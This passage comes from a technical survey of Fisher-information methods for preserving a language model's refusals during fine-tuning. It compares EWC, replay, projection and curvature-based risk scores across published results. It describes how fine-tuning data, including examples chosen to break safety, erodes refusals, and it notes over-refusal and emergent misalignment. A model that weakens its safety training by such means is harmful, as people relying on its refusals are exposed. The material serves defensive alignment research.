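| EWC with sampled labels | 64.77 | 57.58 |
| IEWC | 66.16 | 56.92 |

On images, IEWC gained 2.00 percentage points over EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Sampled labels gained 0.61 points, which could be chance. On the language tasks, the choice of estimator made no clear difference, and EWC was hardly better than no penalty. These results give little reason to expect that a better Fisher estimate will by itself protect a language model's refusals, although the benchmark didn't measure refusals, and the fine-tuning changed only small LoRA matrices. An earlier search in the same work found a variant of IEWC that scored 62.7% on a related set of language tasks, against 59.7% for EWC. In the final test the variant scored slightly below EWC,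 so much of the earlier gain may have come from choosing settings on the test data.

IEWC has a clearer advantage when some of the recorded answers are wrong. In a small two-class network with 5% of its training labels flipped, the flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance in the empirical Fisher and 5% in IEWC. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, flipping a quarter of the labels reduced EWC's accuracy from 56.2% to 27.7% and IEWC's from 59.8% to 53.2%. Safety data can contain the same kind of mistake, such as a harmful answer recorded where a refusal should be. In the two-reply model, one such answer adds as much to the empirical Fisher as 9,801 correct refusals, but counts about as much as one correct refusal in IEWC.

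## Keeping safety training intact during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safe model on new data, even harmless data, can undo its refusals. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to prevent this by penalizing changes to weights that have high Fisher information on safety data. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) introduced EWC for networks that forget earlier tasks as they learn new ones. Safety researchers treat refusing harmful requests as the earlier task and learning from the user's data as the new one.

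### The EWC penalty

In the form that van de Ven gives, fine-tuning with EWC minimises

loss(θ) = loss_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where loss_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θ*_i is the value of weight i in the aligned model, F_i is its diagonal Fisher on the safety data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the second term is the formula ½ dᵀFd without the interactions between weights. It therefore estimates how far the model's replies to harmful prompts have moved. The procedure has five steps:

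1. Save a copy of the aligned weights θ*.
2. Estimate F on safety prompts, and keep the values fixed from then on.
3. Choose λ, ideally by trying several values and comparing the results on separate validation prompts.
4. Fine-tune on the new data with the penalty in the loss.
5. Measure ASR and utility, and compare them with the same fine-tuning at λ = 0.

For a model with eight billion weights, the saved weights and the Fisher values take up another 64 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. But the developer needs the safety data only in step 2, which helps if they can't share it with whoever does the fine-tuning.

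*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* derives the penalty from Bayes' rule. It treats what the old data imply about the weights as the prior for the new data, then uses the Laplace approximation to turn that prior into a quadratic penalty. The derivation also gives a theoretical value for λ. If F and the new loss are both averages per example, λ is the number of safety examples divided by the number of new ones, so 10,000 safety examples and 5,000 new ones give a λ of 2. Researchers usually tune λ instead, partly because the theoretical value can be far too small.

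### How the Fisher estimate changes the protection

Take the model that refuses 99 times in 100, and let a single weight θ measure how far its refusal logit has fallen. The aligned value is 0. The new task pulls θ towards 2 with a loss of ½(θ − 2)², which has a curvature of 1, and λ is 100. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

θ = 2 / (1 + 100F)

| Importance score | F | Final θ | Harmful requests the model answers |
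|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Empirical Fisher from recorded refusals | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 6.8% |
| True Fisher | 0.0099 | 1.005 | 2.7% |
| EWC-DR (reversed logits) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.0% |

The penalty barely reduces the movement of θ with the empirical Fisher, but halves it with the true Fisher. At the theoretical λ of 2, θ would be left at 1.96 even with the true Fisher.

When only one weight matters, tuning λ can correct for a bad Fisher estimate. The empirical Fisher with λ = 9,900 gives the same solution as the true Fisher with λ = 100. With several weights, a single λ can't correct errors that differ between them. The logit that chooses between "I cannot" and "I can't" has an empirical Fisher of 0.25 on the same recorded refusals, 2,500 times that of the refusal logit. Any λ large enough to protect the refusal would almost completely freeze the wording and every other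 weight with a similar score. If the new task requires changing those weights, utility drops before λ is large enough to protect the refusal.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports the same failure in a very different kind of model. When the researchers computed the Fisher after training had converged, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data and had no effect. They squared the gradients of whole batches, which probably made the values even smaller. To fix this, they computed the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable. Someone who downloads a finished chat model can't do this, and a Fisher computed that early measures sensitivity in a model that has not yet learned the behaviour properly.

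### Penalising LoRA's matrices or the change they produce

Most of the experiments below use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) proves that using EWC to penalise changes to A and B separately, with a Fisher for each, generally differs from penalising the change their product makes to W.

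Penalizing A and B separately can make the penalty for changing W much too small. Suppose A and B are single numbers a and b, and that training starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0, since LoRA normally starts with one matrix at zero. The gradient for a is b times the gradient for W, so it is zero, and a gets no protection. The Fisher of b is a² = 0.01 times that of W. If training then moves both numbers to 1, W changes by 1, but the separate penalties add up to only a hundredth of the penalty computed on W directly. *Revisiting Weight Regularization* solves this by training only A and B but computing the Fisher and the penalty for their product.

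### EWC compared with replaying safety examples

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether elastic weight consolidation (EWC) preserves refusals. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), film review sentiment (SST2) or Python programming, with no harmful examples. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful prompts, using Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge.

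They compared EWC with five other methods from continual learning, the study of how networks learn tasks in sequence. Each cell shows the ASR, then the score on the new task, both in percent.

| Method | What it adds to fine-tuning | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | Penalises moving weights with high Fisher values | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
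| MagMax | Merges the models afterwards, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Keeps internal states on the new data close to the aligned model's | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored refusals | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a short unlearning step before each update | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
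| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Replays stored harmful prompts and keeps the logits close to the aligned model's | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC lowered the ASR on every task, although on mathematics the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. EWC improved safety much more on code, but the model solved about 14 of the 164 test problems instead of 34. The three methods that keep safety examples had ASRs of at most 1.6% while storing only 250 examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code.

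Refresh Learning also uses the Fisher, in an unlearning step that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the safety Fisher, so weights with low Fisher values change most. It replays refusals as well, so its low attack success rate (ASR) is weak evidence of how much the Fisher contributes.

Alssum and colleagues left EWC out of their second experiment, in which 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Plain fine-tuning gave ASRs of 77% to 87%, while DER's stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%. A-GEM protected less well than it had without harmful data, with ASRs of up to 16.6%. LwF's results on mathematics and sentiment were identical to those without harmful data, which suggests a copying error, and its ASR on mathematics rose to 55.6% when 20% of the examples were harmful. DER's ASR reached only 4.8% when 30% were harmful. With 50 stored examples and 10% harmful data, DER's ASR on mathematics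 was 3.5%.

Models fine-tuned with DER on poisoned data refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning. ASR doesn't measure this over-refusal, and there is no such figure for EWC.

### Why EWC did worse

Alssum and colleagues don't report λ, how they estimated the Fisher, or how much the results vary between runs. Poor tuning could explain part of the gap. On mathematics, EWC lowered the task score by only one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, so the penalty could probably have been stronger. On code, the penalty looks too strong, because the model lost more than half of its score, yet the ASR was still 17 times DER's. Tuning alone probably wouldn't fix the code result, since a smaller λ would presumably have raised the ASR and a larger one would have lowered the score further.

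The estimator may be a second cause, because the safety data contained recorded refusals, and the empirical Fisher is close to zero on refusals the model has already learned. The description of EWC also leaves unclear whether the penalty applied to the LoRA matrices or to their product.

The most important cause is probably that EWC's information about safety is out of date as soon as training starts. In the two-reply model, the gradient from a replayed refusal is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusal, so it grows from 0.01 to 0.5 as p falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Replay pushes back harder as the behaviour weakens, whereas EWC keeps using the Fisher values from before fine-tuning. DER also avoids the problem of confident refusals, because it penalises the squared change in the logit whatever the probability of refusal. A fall of 4.6 in the logit adds about 21 to DER's penalty and 0.10 to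 EWC's, before either is multiplied by its strength. However, A-GEM and Refresh Learning use ordinary refusals and did about as well as DER, so access to safety examples during training seems to matter more than the form of the loss. Sweeping λ with both recorded and sampled replies would show how much of the gap remains.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) obtained a similar ranking in a longer experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Their safety score averages truthfulness, freedom from social bias and the refusal rate on harmful prompts, so it is not comparable with an ASR.

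| Method | Safety score | Average score on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing 10% safety data into each task | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

EWC recovered 8.5 of the 47.8 points that plain LoRA lost. Mixing in safety data recovered 21.2 and did less harm to the new tasks. The two methods ranked the same way on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Because this second study found the same pattern, one badly chosen λ is less likely to explain the results of Alssum and colleagues.

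### Using the Fisher to block directions

SafeAnchor uses Fisher information too, but to choose directions in which the weights may not move. It computes the full empirical Fisher of each layer's LoRA matrices on 500 examples and keeps the eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total, about eight per layer. If V contains these eigenvectors, it replaces each gradient g from the new task with

g − V Vᵀ g

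which has no component along them. After each task it recomputes the Fisher and merges the new directions with the old ones.

Strict projection raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. A looser version, which lets through some of the blocked gradient in layers where the Fisher information is small, scored 82.4 on safety and 60.8 on tasks. Adding a penalty on changes in the model's replies to safety prompts and a short replay of safety data when refusals drop too far raised the safety score to 85.2, so most of the gain came from the projection.

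A likely reason projection works better than EWC is that eigenvectors don't depend on the scale of the Fisher. If every Fisher value is a hundred times too small, EWC's penalty is a hundred times weaker, but the strict projection is unchanged. The looser version loses some of this advantage because it lets through a fraction of the gradient that the strict version blocks. That fraction is 1 − 0.5 × (the sum of the layer's eigenvalues), or zero if that is negative, so almost the whole gradient would get through in a layer with very small Fisher values.

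The experiment doesn't show that the blocked directions are specific to safety. The 500 examples include harmless prompts with helpful answers, and the largest eigenvalues may come from replies to which the model assigned low probability. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that a random subset of training data gave a much flatter spectrum, but they don't report what happens to safety when the method blocks eight random directions, or eight taken from harmless data alone.

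### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA combines a projection with a penalty. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, compute the eigenvectors of an empirical Fisher and use the top ones to split the LoRA update into two parts:

ΔW_A = P(AB), ΔW_T = (I − P)(AB)

P projects onto the top eigenvectors, for instance those that account for 80% of the total. The first part, ΔW_A, should contain the changes that endanger alignment, and the second, ΔW_T, the changes that the new task needs. The loss includes a Fisher-weighted penalty on ΔW_A, a separate penalty on ΔW_T, and a "collision" penalty when the two parts change the same weights or point in similar directions. In the worked example, with Fisher values of 9 and 1, the penalty for a change of a given size is nine times as large in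 the first direction as in the second.

Fine-tuning on summarisation with plain LoRA reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 91.3% to 71.4%. With AlignGuard-LoRA the rate was 92.3%, and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was less than 0.4 points below plain LoRA's.

The main weakness is that Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix with the gradient of the task loss, so its top eigenvectors are the directions that matter most for the new task. As Springer and colleagues point out, alignment loss depends on how the model changes on alignment prompts, which may be very different from the fine-tuning data. To defend their choice, Das and colleagues moved the weights along each eigenvector and found that refusals changed more along those with larger eigenvalues. But a large enough disturbance in any sensitive direction could damage refusals along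 with everything else. The test would be more convincing if they had also shown that ordinary performance survived.

The paper reports that removing the Fisher penalty increased alignment drift by about 17%, but it is hard to tell how much this changed refusals. The drift score adds the absolute change in the refusal rate to half the change in toxicity. With the full method, the refusal rate changed by only one percentage point, in the safe direction, so a 17% increase in that change would be about a fifth of a point. Elsewhere the paper puts the effect of removing any single component at 8% to 15%, which doesn't fit the 17%. It also describes the refusal result as a 50% reduction in drift, although the refusal rate fell 19.9 points with plain LoRA and did not fall with the full method.

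The evaluation is also narrow. The unsafe prompts come from DriftCheck, a benchmark that Das and colleagues built for this work, and the only model is a "LLAMA 3 (7B)", a size that Meta did not release. They also don't compare their method with a penalty of equal strength on all weights. That comparison matters because every term in the loss discourages large updates in some way, and smaller updates may preserve refusals regardless of which directions the Fisher information selects.

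### A Fisher-weighted penalty for guard models

Some developers place a guard model in front of their main model to screen requests. Guard models can lose their safety training in the same way when developers adapt them to a specialised field. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, AAAI symposium, 2026) proposes Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularisation (FW-SSR) to prevent this.

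FW-SSR penalises changes in a model's internal states instead of its weights. Before fine-tuning, it records these states for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and extracts 32 directions from them, with extra emphasis on the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning it runs the original and the current model on the same prompts and penalises differences along those directions. Each direction has its own weight:

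F_j = average of (u_j · h)²

where h is the internal state and u_j the direction. The method refreshes these weights every 50 steps, and it raises λ when the gradients of the task and the penalty conflict.

Hossain and colleagues call F_j a diagonal approximation of Fisher information, but its formula contains no gradient. F_j measures how large the internal state is along a direction, which can differ completely from how much that direction affects the output. A component that always equals 10 and doesn't affect the reply would get a weight of 100, while one that varies between −1 and 1 and determines the reply would get at most 1. The results are therefore not evidence for or against Fisher information.

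They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching for keywords.

| Guard model | Refusals before | After plain fine-tuning | After FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

With 20 prompts, each one changes the score by five percentage points. The keyword test also suits guard models poorly, because they label requests as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard-3, a widely used guard model, scored 5% before any fine-tuning, and its score improved after the fine-tuning that supposedly damaged it. A larger test on WildGuard used LlamaGuard-3 as the judge and found an ASR of 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after it and 3.6% with FW-SSR. This is better evidence that the method is useful, although it still doesn't measure how well WildGuard classifies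 requests.

Granite Guardian's collapse may also have little to do with safety. After plain fine-tuning, none of its outputs were refusals or harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues describe such outputs as incoherent, so the model had probably lost its other abilities too.

Hossain and colleagues list ablations among their contributions but give no results for FW-SSR without the Fisher weights, so equal weights on all 32 directions might work just as well. The method resembles DER and LwF more than EWC, since it runs safety prompts throughout training and keeps the model's internal states close to their earlier values. Hossain and colleagues chose internal states partly because they consider EWC incompatible with LoRA's frozen weights, but penalising the product of the LoRA matrices makes the two compatible.

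### Averaging the weights instead

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, used neither a Fisher nor any safety data. During fine-tuning they kept a moving average of the weights:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on two sets of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. The table gives the ASR, measured by keywords, and then a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

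| Method | Needs safety data | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 15.96% / 4.46 | 18.46% / 4.98 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | No | 14.42% / 3.81 | 18.46% / 4.13 |
| Better training settings | No | 4.62% / 4.89 | 8.08% / 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.70% / 4.33 | 3.08% / 5.38 |
| Replaying safety examples | Yes | 4.81% / 4.30 | 9.81% / 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% / 3.81 | 2.31% / 4.16 |

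Changing the learning rate, batch size and similar settings removed more than half of the harm, so any test of EWC needs a well-tuned baseline. LoRA without any safety measure also lowered the ASR on Dolly to 3.72%. Weight averaging was less effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. It lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak from 57.5% to 37.25%.

The published formula doesn't explain why averaging works. Kim and colleagues got the 2.70% with η = 0.25, but at that value the original weights' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps, so the average would be nearly the same as the current weights. Perhaps the code mixes in the original weights differently. In a separate test, mixing the fine-tuned model with the original at a weight of 0.5 brought the ASR below 3%, which supports the idea that staying close to the aligned weights helps.

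Kim and colleagues tested the equal penalty, a control that most of the EWC experiments lack. It barely improved safety and lowered the MT-Bench score, so a good weighting could still help. But they didn't test EWC, and their models and data differ from those of Alssum and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two sets of results whether Fisher weights preserve refusals better than equal weights.

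### Recognising a penalty that isn't working

If the penalty is too weak, fine-tuning with EWC gives nearly the same ASR, task score and weights as fine-tuning without it. EWC's result on mathematics comes close to this pattern. A penalty that is very small relative to the loss, as in the battery model, is another warning sign, but it can mislead because a strong penalty can also end up small. In the one-weight example, the penalty at the solution is 0.0196 both when F = 0.0001 and when F = 1, but the weight moves by 1.98 in the first case, where the penalty barely restrains it, and by only 0.02 in the second. Researchers should therefore record how far the weights moved as well as the size of the penalty.

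If the penalty is too strong, the ASR stays low but the model fails to learn the new task, and its loss on the new training data stops falling early. Lowering λ should then improve the task score before the ASR rises much. If the ASR rises first, the penalty is probably restricting the wrong weights.

If the penalty protects the wrong weights, the model will either lose its refusals or fail to learn the task across a wide range of λ, even though replaying safety examples on the same data preserves refusals and lets the model learn the task. The code result in *Unforgotten Safety* may be an example, but one value of λ isn't enough to tell. A useful control is to shuffle the Fisher values among the weights within each layer and train again with the same λ. This keeps the distribution of penalties but randomizes which weights receive them, so if the shuffled version does as well, the Fisher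 isn't identifying the weights that matter.

Which weights should be protected depends on the behaviour being preserved. Liu and Chang criticise Memory Aware Synapses, a variant of EWC that scores weights by their effect on the size of a network's outputs, because it protects weights behind strongly negative logits. In an image classifier, those logits belong to classes the model has ruled out, so Liu and Chang call protecting the weights behind them redundant. But when a language model receives a harmful request, the strongly negative logit may belong to "Sure", and keeping that logit low is much of what safety training achieved.

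## Predicting which fine-tuning runs will damage safety

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may not be able to add a penalty to their training, but it can reject a data set or test the result more carefully if it knows which runs are likely to damage refusals. The formula ½dᵀFd, on which EWC bases its penalty, could also be used to predict this, because it estimates the damage from an update d without generating replies to harmful prompts.

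### Turning a safety Fisher into a risk score

The formula is easiest to read in terms of the Fisher's eigenvectors v_j and their eigenvalues λ_j:

½ dᵀFd = ½ Σ_j λ_j (v_j · d)²

A fine-tuning update damages safety if it moves the weights far along eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix that have large eigenvalues. A developer can therefore compute the Fisher on safety data, keep the leading eigenvectors, measure how far each data set's update moves the weights along them, and rank the data sets by the total.

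Random updates should score almost nothing. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update of length η to n weights does damage averaging η²/(2n) times the sum of the eigenvalues. If refusals depend on 100 directions in a model with eight billion weights, only about one part in 80 million of a random update's squared length falls in those directions. Yet fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions can destroy a model's refusals, so real updates must reach the sensitive directions far more than chance would predict. The new data's gradient may point into them from the start. Springer and colleagues argue that even if it doesn't, training can turn towards them later.

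### How a harmless first step can lead to damage

Their theory, in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, keeps the idealised assumption that the aligned model's replies match the desired ones exactly. Let P be the projection onto the k leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights, and H the Hessian of that loss. The "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

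1. Low-rank sensitivity: the k leading eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. Initial orthogonality: Pg is at most ε in length, so the first step barely touches the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: F^½PHg is at least γ in length, so the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have moved by

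θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + O(t³)

Initial orthogonality keeps most of the first term out of the sensitive directions but does nothing about the second. Springer and colleagues conclude that for small t

‖F^½ P (θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λ₁ εt − O(t³)

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose x helps with the new task and has no effect on refusals, while y affects refusals and has a Fisher value of 1. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and both weights start at zero. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, and y grows roughly as t²/2, where t is training time. The safety loss ½y² is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2, sixteen times as much.

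Springer and colleagues derive this fourth-power law. Displacement grows with t², and loss grows with the square of displacement, so it grows with t⁴. If the first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, displacement grows with t and loss with t². Because t includes the learning rate, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps.

The published proof has a gap. The error in its quadratic formula for the damage grows with the cube of the update size, so it is of order t³. For small t, this is larger than the t⁴ term that the proof needs to bound. The t⁴ rate is probably still right. If the first gradient has exactly no effect on the safe replies, their log-probabilities change only at order t², and KL divergence grows with the square of that change. But the change also depends on the curvature of the log-probabilities, which can add to the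 coupling term or cancel it. A large γ therefore makes damage of order t⁴ likely but does not guarantee it.

The degradation that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only for a model that meets all three parts of the condition, and only early in training. They did not measure γ in any model or check whether loss rises with the fourth power of time. Measuring the loss after each of the first few dozen steps would test this with fairly little compute. On logarithmic axes, the slope should be about 4 if the path has to turn first and about 2 if it starts out in a harmful direction.

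The indirect evidence is mixed. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (ICML 2026) fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on narrow data and then resumed training on its pre-training data. It split each step's damage to the fine-tuned behaviour into a gradient term and a curvature term. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data had been narrower, and it could erase the behaviour even when the two gradients did not conflict. This term measures the curvature of the loss on the behaviour being forgotten, so the result supports the damage formula but doesn't test whether the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path.

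*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) gives some reason to doubt initial orthogonality. After one update of harmless fine-tuning, the change in the model's internal states had a cosine of 0.43 with a direction pointing back towards an earlier stage of training. By step 20, the cosine was 0.65. Blocking movement along that direction reduced harmful replies from 19.0% to 8.5%. So at least some of the harmful movement seems to begin at once, although it also strengthens over the first steps, as it would on a curved path. However, a large cosine between changes in internal states and this direction doesn't necessarily mean a large overlap with the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher.

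### Testing the overlap score

Springer and colleagues computed an empirical Fisher for each weight matrix from the gradients of 100 safe replies in the BeaverTails data set. To make this feasible, they multiplied each gradient by a matrix of random signs, which compresses it to 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. They compressed the finished weight update ΔW with the same matrix R and calculated

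overlap score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW)

The eigenvalues of the compressed Fisher fell off sharply, which Guo and colleagues take as confirmation of low-rank sensitivity. Some of that drop is guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. They used science questions as a control. In the off-the-shelf Llama model, the largest eigenvalue made up an average of 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions, with estimated ranks of 8 and 11 respectively. The safety Fisher is therefore somewhat more concentrated, but part of the difference could come from the wording. Refusals resemble each other much more than answers to science questions do, so their gradients probably do too.

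*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides stronger evidence that harmful updates follow sensitive directions. It examines models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Eight directions built from those models' weight updates had 6.92 times the total curvature of eight comparable random directions. The behavioural loss rose with the square of the distance along the update-based directions, as the quadratic approximation predicts.

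Springer and colleagues tested the overlap score by fine-tuning two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven data sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the average rating.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
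| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

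When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the overlap score was high for the harmful replies and the two sets of bad advice, and much lower for the summaries, the random Alpaca examples and the mathematics. But the score for the Alpaca set chosen to break safety did not clearly stand out from those of the benign sets. They suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this.

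The score's failure on the chosen Alpaca examples is more serious than one miss in seven, because they are the only data in the test that look harmless but do much more damage than ordinary instructions in both models. A developer can recognize the bad medical advice just by reading it, so the score is less needed there. The mathematics data look like a second miss in Qwen, where they raised the harm rating to 3.42 despite their low overlap.

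With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher a poorer guide, or that the damage depends more on curvature than the score can capture. Companies that offer fine-tuning often use LoRA, so a score that fails for LoRA is of limited use to them.

The score's formula also causes two problems. Apart from the compression, the score is the average of (gradient · ΔW)² over the 100 safe replies, where gradient · ΔW estimates how much the update changes a reply's log-likelihood. Squaring removes the sign, so an update that makes safe replies more likely can score as high as one that makes them less likely. A data set made up entirely of refusals could therefore look dangerous. Doubling an update also quadruples its score, so a data set may rank high simply because it moved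 the weights further. Springer and colleagues don't compare the score with the natural baseline, the size of the update alone.

### Forecasting before training

The score can be computed only after training because it needs ΔW, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk before deployment from the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher. By then, a developer can run the 520 requests and measure the harm directly. Using the score would avoid generating and judging the replies, and it might flag damage that a particular set of test prompts misses, but a developer can't use it to rule out a data set before training on it.

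Other methods use only the starting model. *GradShield* (2026) uses the gradient for a single safety prompt to score each fine-tuning example by whether the step it causes would raise or lower a safety score. This keeps the sign that the overlap score loses, but it ignores the terms through which curvature acts, which grow with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) compares two tasks by the cosine between their Fisher matrices, which shows whether the tasks depend on similar directions but not whether training on one would help or harm the other. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, uses only the data and studies how similar the fine-tuning examples are to those used in safety training.

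Guo and colleagues tested how much protection a gradient-based forecast could give. They ranked Alpaca examples with two published methods, one that measures how closely each example's gradient matches that of openly harmful data and one that finds outliers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 examples ranked least dangerous. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Safety training beforehand | 100 random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Least outlying |
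|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf chat model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing examples by their gradients reduced the damage in five of six cases, so the ranking has some predictive value. But whichever selection was used, the fine-tuned model still answered more than half of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. This is consistent with a path that turns but doesn't prove it, because an example can rank low on conflict and still have a gradient that overlaps with the safety Fisher's leading directions.

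A forecast that includes curvature may take less computation than Springer and colleagues suggest. They call second-order analysis computationally prohibitive, which is true for the whole Hessian H, but γ depends only on the product Hg. Estimating Hg takes two gradient calculations. The first gives g, and the second gives the gradient after a tiny step along g. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, approximates Hg. Comparing Hg with the gradients of the safe replies would then give an estimate of the coupling. Numerical precision could be a problem in a large model, but the calculation takes much less compute than a training run.

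*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) offers another measure that needs little compute, relative critical sharpness. It uses a few forward passes to estimate the curvature of one task's loss along another task's update direction. The paper uses it to choose how much pre-training data to mix into fine-tuning. If a loss on refusals replaced the pre-training loss, the measure might give a warning of safety damage within the first few updates of a run.

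### An ellipsoid of safe updates

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, use the cost formula to set a limit in advance. They call an update δ safe if

½ δᵀFδ ≤ ε

where F is the Fisher on alignment data and ε the largest loss the developer will accept. The safe updates form an ellipsoid around the aligned weights, which extends a distance √(2ε/λ_j) along each eigenvector. For the pair of weights used earlier to illustrate interactions, with eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01, a limit of ε = 0.01 allows a movement of 0.10 in the sensitive direction and 1.41 in the other. The "alignment tax" is the improvement on the new task that the developer gives up by staying inside.

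Batra and colleagues find that alignment erodes quadratically over a sequence of updates. This is consistent with the fourth-power law, because both results come from the same formula, in which damage grows with the square of displacement in a sensitive direction. They differ only in the path they assume the weights take. If every update adds the same displacement in that direction, ten updates move the weights ten times as far as one and do a hundred times the damage. If the path has to turn toward that direction first, displacement grows with the square of time, so damage grows with the fourth power.

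In tests on LLaMA-3-8B with 30 tasks, predicted and actual degradation agreed with an R² of 0.991, which is much better evidence for the formula than seven data sets and a visual comparison. The formula still can't forecast degradation from the data alone, because it needs δ. Also, if the R² is a squared correlation, it could reach 0.99 even if every prediction were six times too low, like the one for the two-reply model at a refusal probability of 0.5. The same applies to the R² of 0.887 between the diagonal and the full Fisher. A diagonal that underestimates all degradation by the same factor would still rank the updates correctly, but that factor matters for setting ε.

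### Curvature against projections and penalties

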